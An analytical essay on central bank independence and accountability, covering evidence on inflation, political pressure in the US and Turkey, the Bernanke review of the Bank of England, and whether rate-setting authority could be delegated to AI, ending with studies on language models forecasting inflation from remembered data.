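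Even where inflation fell, it is hard to credit independence. Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform, and inflation in Bolivia, Chile and Greece began to fall before theirs. Because governments often adopt independence as one part of a programme against inflation, Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations. They also found that government spending tended to rise after reform in the medium group, so the public may get lower inflation but still pay for political favours through the budget. In Colombia, a president who could no longer direct the central bank to lend to favoured firms spent more on public wages and the army instead.

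The dates of new laws can also mislead. Michael Woodford noted in the same discussion that Britain and Sweden made their most important changes after the currency crisis of 1992, several years before the laws of 1998 and 1999 counted in the study. The United States changed its policy dramatically under Paul Volcker, who became Fed chair in 1979, with no change in the Fed's legal independence.

In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque have since used Romelli's index to follow 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. After a reform that increased independence, the money stock grew more slowly relative to output, and the full effect took ten years to appear. The effect was strongest in democracies, which fits poorly with the idea that reform works best under medium constraints. It was also stronger where governments had not reversed earlier reforms.

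These results cover far more reforms, and using an index gives large reforms more weight than small ones. But slower money growth is not the same as lower inflation, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the link between them has weakened in rich countries. Many other things can also change during a ten-year delay. Reforms often follow high inflation, as Jung and colleagues note, so a researcher has to estimate how much of the later improvement would have happened without the reform.

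### Improvement that would have come anyway

Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan raised this problem in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004), which compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. Unusually high inflation often comes from bad luck or a policy mistake that the country would have corrected anyway, so it tends to return towards the average even without a target. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

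The table shows four invented countries.

| Country | Adopts a target? | Inflation before | Inflation after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10% | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| B | Yes | 8% | 2.5% | 5.5 points |
| C | No | 8% | 2.5% | 5.5 points |
| D | No | 4% | 1.5% | 2.5 points |

Inflation falls by an average of 6.25 points in the countries with targets and 4 points in the others, so a simple comparison credits targets with 2.25 points. But B and C started at the same rate and improved by the same amount. In all four countries, inflation afterwards equals 0.5 plus a quarter of inflation before, so the target made no difference. Ball and Sheridan made this correction by fitting

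change in inflation = a + b × target + c × initial inflation

where "target" is 1 for countries that adopted one and 0 for the rest. Once they allowed for initial inflation, b was close to zero, and they found no clear benefit for growth either.

The study compared seven countries with thirteen, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. The comparison group also included countries that were fighting inflation by similar means. Germany's central bank had long aimed openly at low inflation, and the Fed was pursuing it without a published numerical target. If both groups were doing much the same thing, their results would differ little even if the approach worked. Ball and Sheridan's evidence therefore counts against the claim that a formal target was necessary, but it is less informative about whether a commitment to low inflation helps.

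The same problem affects studies of independence. Argentina's inflation was in the thousands of per cent shortly before its reform and could hardly have stayed that high. Acemoglu and colleagues control for inflation in the previous five years in some of their estimates, which removes part of the problem.

### When politicians get their way

If independence lowers inflation, taking it away should raise inflation. Richard Nixon blamed tight monetary policy for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. White House recordings from 1971 show him pressing Arthur Burns, the Fed chair he had chosen, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. The Fed's interest rate fell from more than 5% in the autumn of 1971 to less than 3.5% early in 1972. Nixon won easily, and inflation rose from about 3% in 1972 to more than 12% by the end of 1974.

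It is hard to say how much of that rise Nixon's pressure caused. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and Nixon's August 1971 price controls delayed some inflation until after the election. Burns also doubted that higher interest rates could do much about inflation driven by wage demands, so he might have kept policy loose even without pressure. The Fed's legal independence did not change, so an index based on laws would give the same score to Burns's Fed and to Volcker's, which brought inflation down.

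Thomas Drechsel tried to isolate the effect of political pressure in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024). He used archives to count meetings and calls between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160, compared with six for Bill Clinton. Presidents may call for reasons other than pressure, such as a financial crisis, so Drechsel used the well-documented pressure of late 1971 to identify how political pressure shows up in the data. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by roughly 7% to 8% in the long run, with no lasting gain in output. Spread over ten years, that is less than one percentage point of extra inflation a year.

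Drechsel's study comes closer to a causal estimate than any of the cross-country studies, because it follows one institution and tries to separate political pressure from other reasons for loose monetary policy. But it depends heavily on Drechsel's interpretation of Nixon's behaviour. If Burns would have cut rates anyway, the method attributes some of Burns's own mistakes to Nixon.

Turkey is a more extreme case, and the pressure was public. From 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could appoint and dismiss the central bank's governor by decree. He removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the third two days after the bank raised its interest rate to 19%. Erdoğan held that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of the standard view. From September 2021 the bank cut its rate repeatedly, to 14% by the end of the year and 8.5% by early 2023. The currency collapsed,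 and official inflation rose from just under 20% in September 2021 to about 85% in October 2022.

Other countries faced the same rise in energy and food prices. Brazil's central bank raised its rate from 2% to 13.75% between March 2021 and August 2022, and inflation there peaked at about 12%. The many differences between Brazil and Turkey, including Brazil's large exports of food and oil, are unlikely to explain an inflation gap of more than 70 percentage points. The direction of cause is also unusually clear, because Erdoğan publicly called for lower rates, dismissed officials who resisted and got the cuts he wanted.

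Turkey's experience shows how much damage a determined leader with a mistaken theory can do, but not what an ordinary finance minister with competent advisers would do, which is the comparison that matters for most democracies. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed new officials and let them raise the interest rate to 50%. Inflation fell from about 75% in May 2024 to about 44% at the end of that year. The higher rates reduced inflation even though legal protection had not returned and Erdoğan could still dismiss the governor at will, but keeping them high depended on his consent.

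Turkey was also one of Romer's six successes, because its inflation had fallen clearly after its 2001 reform. A study that ended in 2005 would count the reform as a lasting success. Jung and colleagues note that governments can regain control through political appointments, even where the rest of the law stays in place.

### The surge of 2021–2023

Inflation after the pandemic gave researchers a new test, because a similar shock hit many countries at once. *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* (Imam and Poghosyan, 2025) compared 33 countries with inflation targets to 37 without them. Inflation peaked at around 9% on average in both groups. Central banks with targets raised interest rates by more, but inflation then fell faster in the countries without targets.

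Imam and Poghosyan also found that countries whose central banks had above-average legal independence had lower and steadier inflation before 2022, but a larger surge afterwards. By the last quarter of 2022, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, if the paper's figure shows the difference between the two groups, as its equation implies. The gap had closed by late 2023. When they instead classed a bank as independent if no governor had left irregularly in the previous five years, the result was in the same direction but weaker.

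They suggest that independent banks trusted their own credibility and waited too long to act. Rogoff (2024), who proposed the conservative central banker, argues instead that treating the inflation surge as an excusable forecasting error assumes central banks have more independence under political pressure than they do.

However, the measured gap may be weak evidence about the effect of independence. The test compares each country's inflation with its own average, so a country that went from 2% to 9% counts as having had a larger surge than one that went from 6% to 12%. Countries with a record of low inflation therefore tend to look worse. Many of the most legally independent banks are also in Europe, which depended on Russian gas. Imam and Poghosyan say that allowing for each country's usual inflation accounts for geography, but this removes only differences that stay the same over time,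 not the effect of an energy shock that hit Europe harder in 2022 than in other years.

Stracca (2025), in *The Great Moderation at 40*, finds that dependence on Russian imports was one of the main predictors of how far inflation rose in 37 advanced economies. The effect of this dependence varied with how fast output had grown after the pandemic. Russian gas is therefore a more likely explanation than independence for the larger surge in countries with independent banks. Neither study shows that independence protected a country from the shock. The years after the peak would be a fairer test, because interest rates had time to affect inflation. Imam and Poghosyan found no difference by late 2023.

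### How strong is the case, and for which countries?

The causal evidence is strongest for the harm done when a leader seizes control of interest rates, and most of it comes from Turkey. It applies mainly to countries where courts and parliament cannot stop such a leader. A new law is least likely to help in those countries, as Zimbabwe's experience shows, because a leader who can ignore the constitution can also ignore the central bank's statute.

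Independence often accompanies success in countries where inflation is high and the government is ready to reduce it. The IMF's *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024) cites research on 17 Latin American central banks over a century, linking greater independence to much better inflation outcomes. These are correlations, and a government that reforms its central bank usually reforms its budget or exchange rate as well. Independence may have helped the other reforms last, but cross-country data can't separate its effect from theirs.

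In rich democracies, the correlation between independence and low inflation has faded. Stracca found that the general quality of a country's institutions was consistently linked to its record on inflation and growth from the 1980s onwards, while independence and inflation targets had no significant effect. *Should Central Banks Be Independent?* (Hendrickson, 2026) describes related work by Ed Balls, James Howat and Anna Stansbury. By the early 2000s, inflation was low in most developed countries, although their scores for independence still varied widely. Balls and his colleagues split the scores and found that operational independence was associated with lower inflation, but keeping politicians away from the bank's goals and appointments made no detectable difference. Debelle and Fischer had reached a similar result in 1994. Most rich countries have now granted operational independence,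 so researchers have few countries without it to use for comparison.

Finding no significant effect is also weak evidence that there is none. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate for countries with strong constraints was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.021. For a country with inflation of 5%, the 95% range runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about four. This test could easily fail to detect a reform that cut inflation from 5% to 2%, which would be a great success. In the countries where the case for independence has had most influence, it could even fail to detect an inflation bias of 4 points, the size used in the opening section's invented example.

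## What follows a poor record: explanations, reviews and removal

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than five times the target, and voters could not remove the committee that had missed it. Governments that let officials set interest rates can still demand an explanation, order a review, overrule the officials or dismiss them. After 2021 they often did the first two but hardly ever the others. One reason is that ministers can use the power to punish central bankers for failing against those who are doing their job.

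### Letters and hearings

When inflation is more than one percentage point from target, the Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the chancellor, the British finance minister. The letter has to explain why inflation moved away from the target, what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation will take to return to target and how this approach serves the government's aims. If inflation is still more than a point away three months later, the governor writes again. The chancellor publishes a reply.

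The first letter came in April 2007, when inflation was 3.1%. Mark Carney, then governor, wrote several in 2015 and 2016 because inflation was below 1%. Inflation was above 3% every month from August 2021 to March 2024, so the rule called for ten letters between September 2021 and December 2023. The same governor stayed in office throughout that time, while the chancellor changed three times.

Having to write a letter does little to its author beyond causing embarrassment, and even that fades by the tenth letter. The most useful part is the date when its author expects inflation to return to target, because anyone can check it later. In September 2021 the committee still thought the pressure on prices would be temporary, and each of the next five letters had to explain a higher rate of inflation than the last.

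Members of the committee also answer questions in Parliament. The Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) lists six such hearings in the year to February 2026. Members also send written reports, and the impression these give depends heavily on what the author chooses to emphasize. Bailey's *Report to the Treasury Committee* (2026), for example, described a rise in headline inflation "against the backdrop of continuing underlying disinflation". Members of Parliament can challenge that reading, but they can't change the interest rate or remove the governor.

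Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan object that people too often treat openness as accountability. In a 2026 paper also called *Central bank independence and accountability*, they argue that someone should be able to sanction a central bank that fails to meet its objectives.

### The Bernanke review

In May 2023 the Court, the Bank of England's governing board, commissioned a review of the Bank's forecasting, which Ben Bernanke agreed to lead. He and his team held about 60 interviews. He spent three weeks at the Bank before the November 2023 interest rate decision and sat in on the meetings where the committee made it. His terms of reference covered how the Bank should forecast and explain itself in times of great uncertainty, but excluded an "ex-post review of policy decisions".

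Bernanke praised the staff but found that their tools had been neglected. Some software was so old that finding a data series or drawing a graph took several extra steps, and staff often had to copy results by hand from one model to another. They had patched the system for years, and the quarterly forecast left them little time to rebuild it. They therefore struggled to produce alternative scenarios or to work out which models and judgements had caused past errors.

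In the Bank's main model, COMPASS, the public fully trusts the Bank to meet its target, so inflation always returns to 2%. This may help explain why the Bank's longer forecasts stayed so close to 2% while inflation was rising. Staff also began each forecast from the previous one and adjusted it for news, which made it easy to overlook a change in how the economy worked. Few had long experience of one subject, because changing jobs was the surest way to get promoted. In a staff survey, the average time in a role was about three years.

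| | Bernanke's recommendation | The problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish modernising the data software | Simple tasks took too long |
| 2 | Give model maintenance its own staff and money | The quarterly forecast used up everyone's time |
| 3 | Replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it | The model had serious shortcomings |
| 4 | Cover wages, energy, housing, finance and supply properly, and let inflation expectations drift | Models could miss how a shock spreads |
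| 5 | Report large errors and ask what caused them | Small adjustments hid deeper faults |
| 6 | Reward staff who build up expertise | Staff changed jobs to get promoted |
| 7 | Give the committee alternative scenarios | One forecast says little about risks |
| 8 | Publish some of those scenarios | The public could not see how the committee weighed risks |
| 9 | Rely less on the central forecast, and warn when the committee doubts its assumptions | Market interest rates may not match the committee's view |
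| 10 | Shorten the policy summary and use fewer numbers | The Bank repeated itself |
| 11 | Drop fan charts, and describe uncertainty in other ways | The public paid them little attention |
| 12 | Make the changes in stages, starting with the tools | The other reforms depend on better tools |

The ninth recommendation came from an episode in November 2022, when the Bank forecast a long recession that did not happen. The forecast assumed that interest rates would rise as far as markets expected, but Bailey told reporters that the committee's own view was closer to leaving the rate where it was.

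But the Bank's tools can't be the main reason for its errors in 2021–2023. Bernanke compared one-year-ahead inflation forecasts for spring 2021 to autumn 2023. The Bank's root mean squared error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 at the ECB, 3.1 at the Bank of Canada and 4.7 for private forecasters of British inflation. From 2016 to 2023, the Bank's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the private forecasters, who did not use COMPASS or the Bank's old software. Better tools would have helped the Bank understand its mistakes sooner, but probably wouldn't have prevented the first large one.

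### What the Bank changed

The Bank of England (2024) committed to all twelve recommendations on the day Bernanke published them. Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor in charge of the reforms, said the review made for "uncomfortable reading", according to City AM's *Bank of England’s Lombardelli supports ‘gradual’ interest rate cuts*. In November 2024, she presented the plan for carrying out the recommendations.

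By the summer of 2026 the Bank had adopted a new version of COMPASS, published its first full evaluation of its forecasts and made scenarios a regular part of the committee's discussions. It had kept its fan charts but changed how it draws them. The Bank described the work in its annual report as "a multi-year programme of reform", and it had not yet brought in some of the new data systems. It was also cutting its running costs by 8% in one year and losing 446 staff across the institution, partly to pay for investment in technology.

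Some of Bernanke's advice had already appeared in a 2012 review of the Bank's forecasting by David Stockton, a former Fed official. Stockton criticised the Bank's habit of making small changes to the previous forecast, recommended that it publish alternative scenarios, and raised similar points about staff experience. The Bank could set that advice aside because nobody outside had the power to insist on it. In June 2026 Taylor was still describing a process in which staff build every forecast on the last.

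Bernanke also suggested a test for groupthink. If the Bank's errors come from unpredictable events, such as a jump in energy prices, groupthink is probably not the cause. If they come from faults the Bank has repeatedly failed to correct, it needs to listen to other points of view. The inflation forecasts mostly pass this test, at least for the peak of 2022, but the unemployment forecasts do not, because evaluators found the same bias in them in 2015 and 2026.

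### Forecasts or decisions?

Bernanke's terms of reference did not cover whether the committee had set the wrong interest rate. He noted that all seven central banks he studied were slow to respond to inflation, and that the Bank of England began raising rates after New Zealand and Norway but before Canada, Sweden, the Fed and the ECB. But he said this comparison should carry no "normative implications".

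A column in The National (2024) compared the review to newspapers marking their own work, but granted that Bernanke "does not hold back". Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, said the review had exposed failings that deepened the cost of living crisis. He also thought the Bank had paid too little attention to the monetary causes of inflation. If he is right, the Bank could carry out all twelve recommendations and still repeat the mistake, because new software would not correct what the committee believed about inflation.

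The Court had a reasonable case for a forward-looking review, because officials who expect to be judged with hindsight may become too cautious. But a reviewer can judge a decision on the information available at the time, as the Fed's staff did with their own forecasts. The governor and his deputies, whose decisions the review left out, also sit on the Court, which set the review's terms. Outsiders can't yet review those decisions in the same way, because the Bank releases transcripts of the committee's meetings after eight years. Those for 2021 should appear around 2030.

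Other countries set the scope of their reviews differently. Australia's treasurer, its finance minister, appointed a three-person panel in 2022 to examine the Reserve Bank of Australia, including its past policy. In New Zealand the central bank reviewed its own decisions in 2022, as the law requires every five years, and two outside economists commented on the result. The House of Lords, the upper house of the British Parliament, held its own inquiry into the Bank of England's independence in 2023.

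| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Were past decisions in scope? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | The treasurer | Yes | 51 recommendations, including a separate board to set interest rates |
| New Zealand, 2022 | The central bank | Yes | The bank accepted that, with hindsight, it should have raised rates earlier |
| House of Lords, 2023 | Parliament | In general terms | A call for Parliament to review the Bank every five years |
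| Bernanke, 2024 | The Bank of England's Court | No | Twelve recommendations on forecasting |

The Australian panel advised the government to give up its right to overrule the central bank, even though a politician had chosen the panel. New Zealand's experience suggests that a central bank can criticise its own decisions if the law requires it to review them. The scope of a review may therefore matter more than who appoints the reviewer, although four reviews are too few to be sure.

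### The power to overrule

Australia's government has been able to override its central bank since 1959, through a procedure described in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025). The treasurer and the bank must first try to agree. If they fail, the bank gives the treasurer a written statement of its position, and the treasurer may ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to set the policy by order. The treasurer must tell the bank that the government accepts responsibility, and the bank must carry out the order. Both houses of Parliament receive the order, the government's reasons and the bank's statement.

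No government has used this power. A Labor government followed the panel's advice and tried to abolish it in a 2023 bill, but failed. Morris thinks Parliament was right to keep it. She argues that elected politicians should have the final say because interest rates affect who has a job and who gains or loses wealth, and that the procedure forces politicians to use the power in public.

Her own examples weaken the second part of that argument. Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, says he made the bank raise interest rates by threatening to use the override. John Howard, a Liberal prime minister, threatened to use it over bank lending. The override may therefore have had influence even though nobody has used it. If a private threat is enough, Parliament receives no statement and the government accepts no responsibility.

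Even so, an override has an advantage over dismissal, because it changes one policy and leaves the officials in place. Britain's Treasury can also direct the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. No government has used that power either.

### Dismissal for missing the target

New Zealand came closest to making a central banker's job depend on results. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor signed an agreement that set the inflation target, at first a range of 0% to 2%. The government could dismiss the governor for inadequate performance in meeting the target.

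The economist Carl Walsh showed in 1995 why a contract of this kind is attractive in theory. Suppose the government fines the banker an amount t for each point of inflation. In the notation of the opening section, the banker then wants to minimise

π² + λ(α(π − πᵉ) − k)² + tπ

Once people expect the inflation that the banker will choose, it settles at

π = λαk − t/2

In the opening section's invented example, λαk is 4, so a fine of 8 per point of inflation removes the whole inflation bias. The fine is the same for every point, so it doesn't change how the banker responds to a supply shock. Dismissal is a much cruder penalty. In New Zealand, the governor would have faced no penalty for inflation of 1.9% but might have lost his job at 2.1%.

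Underlying inflation rose slightly above 2% in 1995 and 1996, but Don Brash, the governor, stayed in office. The misses were small, and the agreement excused the direct effects of events such as tax changes and natural disasters. The law also required a judgement that the governor had performed badly, and a missed target could not prove that. At the end of 1996 a new government widened the range to 0% to 3%.

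A committee has set New Zealand's interest rates since 2019, so no single person is responsible for the result. Under the current law, passed in 2021, the government can remove members for just cause, which includes misconduct and neglect of duty, but missing the target does not by itself prove either.

There is a good statistical reason not to dismiss people automatically. Suppose nine central bankers in ten are careful and keep inflation at 2% on average, while the tenth is lax and lets it average 4%. Shocks typically push inflation 1.3 percentage points away from these averages, which is about the size of the Fed staff's one-year forecast errors. The table shows the results of two rules, assuming each year's shock is independent.

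| Dismiss a banker after | Chance for a careful banker | Chance for a lax banker | Share of those dismissed who were careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year above 3% | 22% | 78% | 72% |
| Three years running above 3% | 1% | 47% | 17% |

Under the first rule, most of the people dismissed have done nothing wrong. The second rule works much better, but the table overstates how well, because a single energy shock can keep inflation high for two or three years. The second rule also takes three years to remove anyone, and a lax banker still has a better than even chance of keeping the job.

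### Punishing inconvenient success

When a central banker raises interest rates to bring down inflation, mortgage costs and unemployment rise well before inflation falls. In the meantime the banker must answer for both high inflation and a weak economy, even if the policy is working. A minister who wants lower rates before an election can present this as failure.

Officials who know this may change their decisions even if no one is dismissed. In the opening section's invented example, fear of dismissal could make the conservative banker put the same weight on output as society does. Inflation would then rise from 1% to 4% and society's average loss from 27.9 back to 40, so the government would gain nothing by delegating.

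The clearest case is in Turkey, where the president removed a central bank governor two days after a rate rise. In the United States, the dispute is about what the law allows. A president can remove a member of the Fed's board only "for cause", which the Federal Reserve Act does not define. In August 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to try to dismiss a board member when he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook over a claim that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denied wrongdoing.

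A federal judge blocked Cook's dismissal in September 2025. She held that "cause" probably refers to conduct in office, and that Cook had probably not had a fair chance to answer the claim. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The Supreme Court left Cook in her post while it considered the matter, and heard arguments in January 2026. It had signalled in May 2025 that the Fed might be a special case, describing it as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in an order that let Trump remove officials from two other agencies.

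Also in January 2026, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that prosecutors had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. He called the threat a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. The heads of more than a dozen central banks published a statement of solidarity with him (Biedermann 2026, *The Reasons for Central Bank Independence*).

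Neither accusation concerned the Fed's record on inflation. Trump had spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates while inflation was above target, whereas a president who wanted to punish the Fed for missing its target would have asked for higher rates. A strict definition of cause for removal protects officials from this kind of pressure, but it also protects those who forecast poorly.

### Did anyone lose office?

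Philip Lowe, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, came closest to losing his job over the inflation of 2021–2023. He had said that interest rates were unlikely to rise before 2024, but began raising them in May 2022. The government did not extend his seven-year term when it ended in September 2023, although his two predecessors had each received three-year extensions. The treasurer spoke of fresh leadership but chose Lowe's deputy to replace him.

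Elsewhere, officials mostly kept their posts or won new terms. The US Senate confirmed Powell for a second term in May 2022, when American inflation was above 8%. New Zealand's government reappointed Adrian Orr that November. He resigned in 2025 after a dispute over the central bank's funding.

In Britain, Dave Ramsden began a second five-year term as deputy governor in September 2022, with inflation close to its peak. Of the committee's nine members in June 2026, only he and Bailey had been on it for the August 2021 forecast. The others from 2021 had left when their terms ended. Bailey's single eight-year term runs until March 2028. A governor who can't be reappointed has no reason to please the chancellor, but the chancellor also loses the mildest penalty for a bad record, which is refusing a second term.

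Voters in Britain and the United States removed their governing parties from power in 2024, partly because prices had risen. Politicians therefore bore some of the consequences of inflation even though they had given up control of interest rates.

### Judging the procedure

When the Bank of England announced in November 2026 that it was raising its rate to 4%, most people in Britain could probably have named only one of the nine committee members who voted. In *Opening the Black-Box of Central Banks*, Castañeda and Romero start from this point and ask who should answer for the inflation of 2022. They propose independence with "procedural accountability". Under a standard of this kind, the public would judge how officials reached a decision: what evidence they considered, what reasons they gave and whether they examined their mistakes.

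In their own example, the broad money stock in Britain grew at an annualised rate of more than 19% in the three months to June 2020, which they regard as a warning that the Bank missed. A reviewer judging the procedure only has to ask whether the committee looked at the figures and why it discounted them, whereas judging by results would require establishing that money growth caused the inflation, which economists dispute. Judging the procedure is also fairer to officials who made a sensible decision and then had bad luck.

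But officials can learn to satisfy a procedural test without changing their minds. A committee could put a careful paragraph about money growth in every set of minutes and ignore it. Bernanke listed the Bank's safeguards against groupthink, including outside members, individual votes and regular meetings with businesses and the public. The Bank had all of these in 2021, and the committee still expected inflation to fall back quickly.

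The open letter combines the two standards, because a bad result triggers it and officials must then explain their reasoning. This is a sensible response to a single miss, but results deserve more weight when errors recur. A forecaster who has been wrong in the same direction for years, with no new shock to explain the errors, has a faulty procedure even if the minutes seem well reasoned.

### The energy shock of 2026

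The first severe test of the Bank of England's new methods came when war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. In April the Bank published only scenarios, and its committee held the interest rate at 3.75% by eight votes to one. In June it expected inflation to peak at 3.25%, and there was still talk of lower rates (Jones, 2026, *Cuts to interest rates could resume if energy prices ease*). In September three members voted for a rise but were outvoted. The committee raised the rate on 5 November, and the Bank now expected inflation to average 4.8% in the second quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *Bank of England raises rates for first time since 2023*.

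The new figure was far above the 3.2% peak in July's central forecast but close to the 4.5% peak in the adverse scenario, which assumed oil would be about 30% more expensive and gas about 60%. By late October, oil futures were 38% higher than at the time of the July report and gas futures 81% higher (News, *Bank of England raises interest rate to 4%*, 2026). The committee had seen something close to its November forecast more than three months earlier, which is what Bernanke hoped scenarios would achieve. But the match was partly luck, because the July scenario also assumed that workers and firms would respond strongly to higher energy prices, and in November the Bank saw little evidence of this.

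The committee may have acted on that warning too slowly. Other major central banks had already begun raising rates, and Catherine Mann, who voted for a larger rise in November, said the Bank had been slow to reassure markets that it had inflation under control. Bailey replied that the Bank could safely wait because, when the war began, its rate was already higher than others' and investors had been expecting cuts. The Bank's position was safer than in 2021, when it started from a rate of 0.1%.

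The minutes now make it easier to see who was right. Mann feared that inflation of 3.5% could make people lose confidence in the Bank, while Taylor and Swati Dhingra wanted stronger evidence of second-round effects before raising the rate again. Mann will have the better record if pay and prices speed up in 2027, and Taylor and Dhingra will if inflation falls back with little further tightening. The November 2026 rate rise should have most of its effect on inflation between late 2027 and late 2028, but the current terms of four of the nine people who voted on it, including Mann and Taylor, end by early September 2027.

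## What the precedent offers for delegating authority to AI

Open letters, fixed terms and rules for dismissal are all designed for people who set interest rates. No central bank is known to let an AI system set rates. Economists do use AI to read central bank documents and forecast inflation, and researchers have built artificial rate-setting committees. Whether a central bank should let AI set rates depends on how good the systems are, and on when a democracy may give power to anyone voters cannot remove.

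### When unelected officials may decide

*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023) sets three conditions for giving a policy to an agency that politicians can't instruct. The public must broadly agree on the policy's purpose. That purpose must be one that politicians have trouble sticking to, as in the inflation-bias model. And the agency must not make big choices about basic values or who gains and loses, which rules out tax and social security. A 2018 review of the book in The American Interest, also titled *Unelected Power*, lists two more conditions: a goal that outsiders can monitor, and instruments that people confidently expect to work.

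Expertise is not one of these conditions. Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians, so only the need for commitment justifies letting experts decide. Tucker was writing about human officials, but the argument seems to apply equally to AI. A system that forecasts inflation better than any official is worth consulting, but a committee of people could use its forecasts and still make the decision themselves.

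Morris argues that interest rates fail Tucker's own test. A central bank that raises rates to lower inflation reduces employment and holds down wages, which in her view moves wealth from workers to the owners of capital. Tucker argues that surprise inflation is a tax that no parliament has approved, and she asks why, if so, unelected officials should hold the power to impose it. She acknowledges the usual reply that central bankers have less to gain from misusing this power than politicians facing an election. To make the delegation easier to defend, she proposes compulsory saving and a government job guarantee, so that the bank would rely less on unemployment to control inflation.

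According to Morris, Tucker answers that people of every political creed value stable inflation. That defends the goal, but Morris's objection concerns the harm that reaching it can cause. After the British vote to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. The target did not settle whether the Bank should accept this. The Bank chose to, and its governor said that preventing it would have raised unemployment by 250,000.

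Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), accepts that central bankers make political choices but defends delegating some of them. He argues against the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that elected governments must always be able to reverse the experts' decisions. Van 't Klooster replies that there are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and that they often lack the time and expertise. A ban on delegation would also prevent voters from choosing an independent central bank if they wanted one.

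He puts the burden of proof on the government that delegates, which must show that better policy makes up for the control it loses. It has to say which policies it could no longer pursue, whether it would have wanted them, and why the delegate should do better. Possible reasons include the delegate's technical competency (knowing how to reach the goal) and moral competency (having the right motives to pursue it).

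By this test, a delegation that was once justified may become unjustified. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the ECB worked mainly through short-term interest rates. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, mostly issued by governments but also by car makers, an airline and a gambling company. Van 't Klooster argues that such targeted purchases take more control away from governments and that central bankers have no special competence in them, so he wants reform. Tucker, in an essay for the IMF, warns that politicians can also undermine a central bank by giving it so many responsibilities that any decent official would feel bound to consult them about how to use the bank's powers.

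Van 't Klooster's test is the more useful one for AI because it requires comparing the system with the alternatives. An AI system would have to do better than ministers and also better than an independent committee of people who can read the system's forecasts, which is much harder.

### Blinder's proposal to copy the Fed

In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, suggested in *Is Government Too Political?* that other policies might benefit from the kind of independence the Fed has. He began with the usual reasons for an independent central bank, which are that the work is technical, the effects are slow, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. He found that the same reasons applied to tax policy, which Congress sets itself.

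He sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating it. Congress would decide whether to tax income or spending and how to share the burden between rich and poor. Appointed experts would then design the details. Congress could give them limited powers, or it could vote yes or no on their whole package without amending it. Congress had already used this kind of vote to close military bases, because each member would otherwise have fought to keep the local base open.

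Blinder draws his safeguards from the Fed. Elected politicians create the agency, set its basic goals and appoint its leaders. The agency explains itself in public. Blinder wrote that "delegated authority must be retrievable," and politicians can reverse the agency's decisions in extreme circumstances.

Tucker calls Blinder's proposal tantalising but thinks it shows that a commitment problem can't be a sufficient reason to delegate. Such problems occur in every part of government, so the same reasoning could justify handing almost everything to independent agencies. Blinder would leave the large choices about distribution to Congress, so the two are closer than they first appear, but they differ over whether anyone can separate those choices from the details. This is very hard in tax policy, where a detail such as an exemption for one industry also favours that industry. Blinder concedes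 that lobbying does the most harm in the areas that need the most value judgements, that scientific evidence is rarely conclusive, and that experts have political views.

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) uses a formal model to divide tasks in a similar way. In the model, an independent official is preferable for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. For tasks that redistribute income, the better choice depends on how well the government can instruct the official, but politicians prefer to keep those tasks either way.

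A case for letting AI govern some field would probably resemble Blinder's, since its supporters could describe the system as expert, patient and unaffected by lobbying. Tucker's reply would still hold. But the single vote on a complete package offers a useful arrangement between advising and deciding, in which an AI system could draft the package and a legislature would have to approve it before it took effect.

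### Does the model predict inflation or remember it?

Most recent work uses large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2024 Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used Google's model PaLM to forecast inflation as if from various dates between 2019 and 2023. Its errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years. But the model's training text covered the same period, as *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) points out. Its forecasts for 2022, for example, may therefore reproduce news reports that inflation rose.

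Researchers often try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models follow this instruction. In one example, the prompt is dated 15 May 2005 and gives the Fed's interest rate as 3%, with figures for growth and inflation. It forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002 and asks for the interest rate in May 2006. A second prompt gives the same figures and the same limit on knowledge, but moves the date of the forecast far beyond the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of answers to both prompts, but none of the tested models did.

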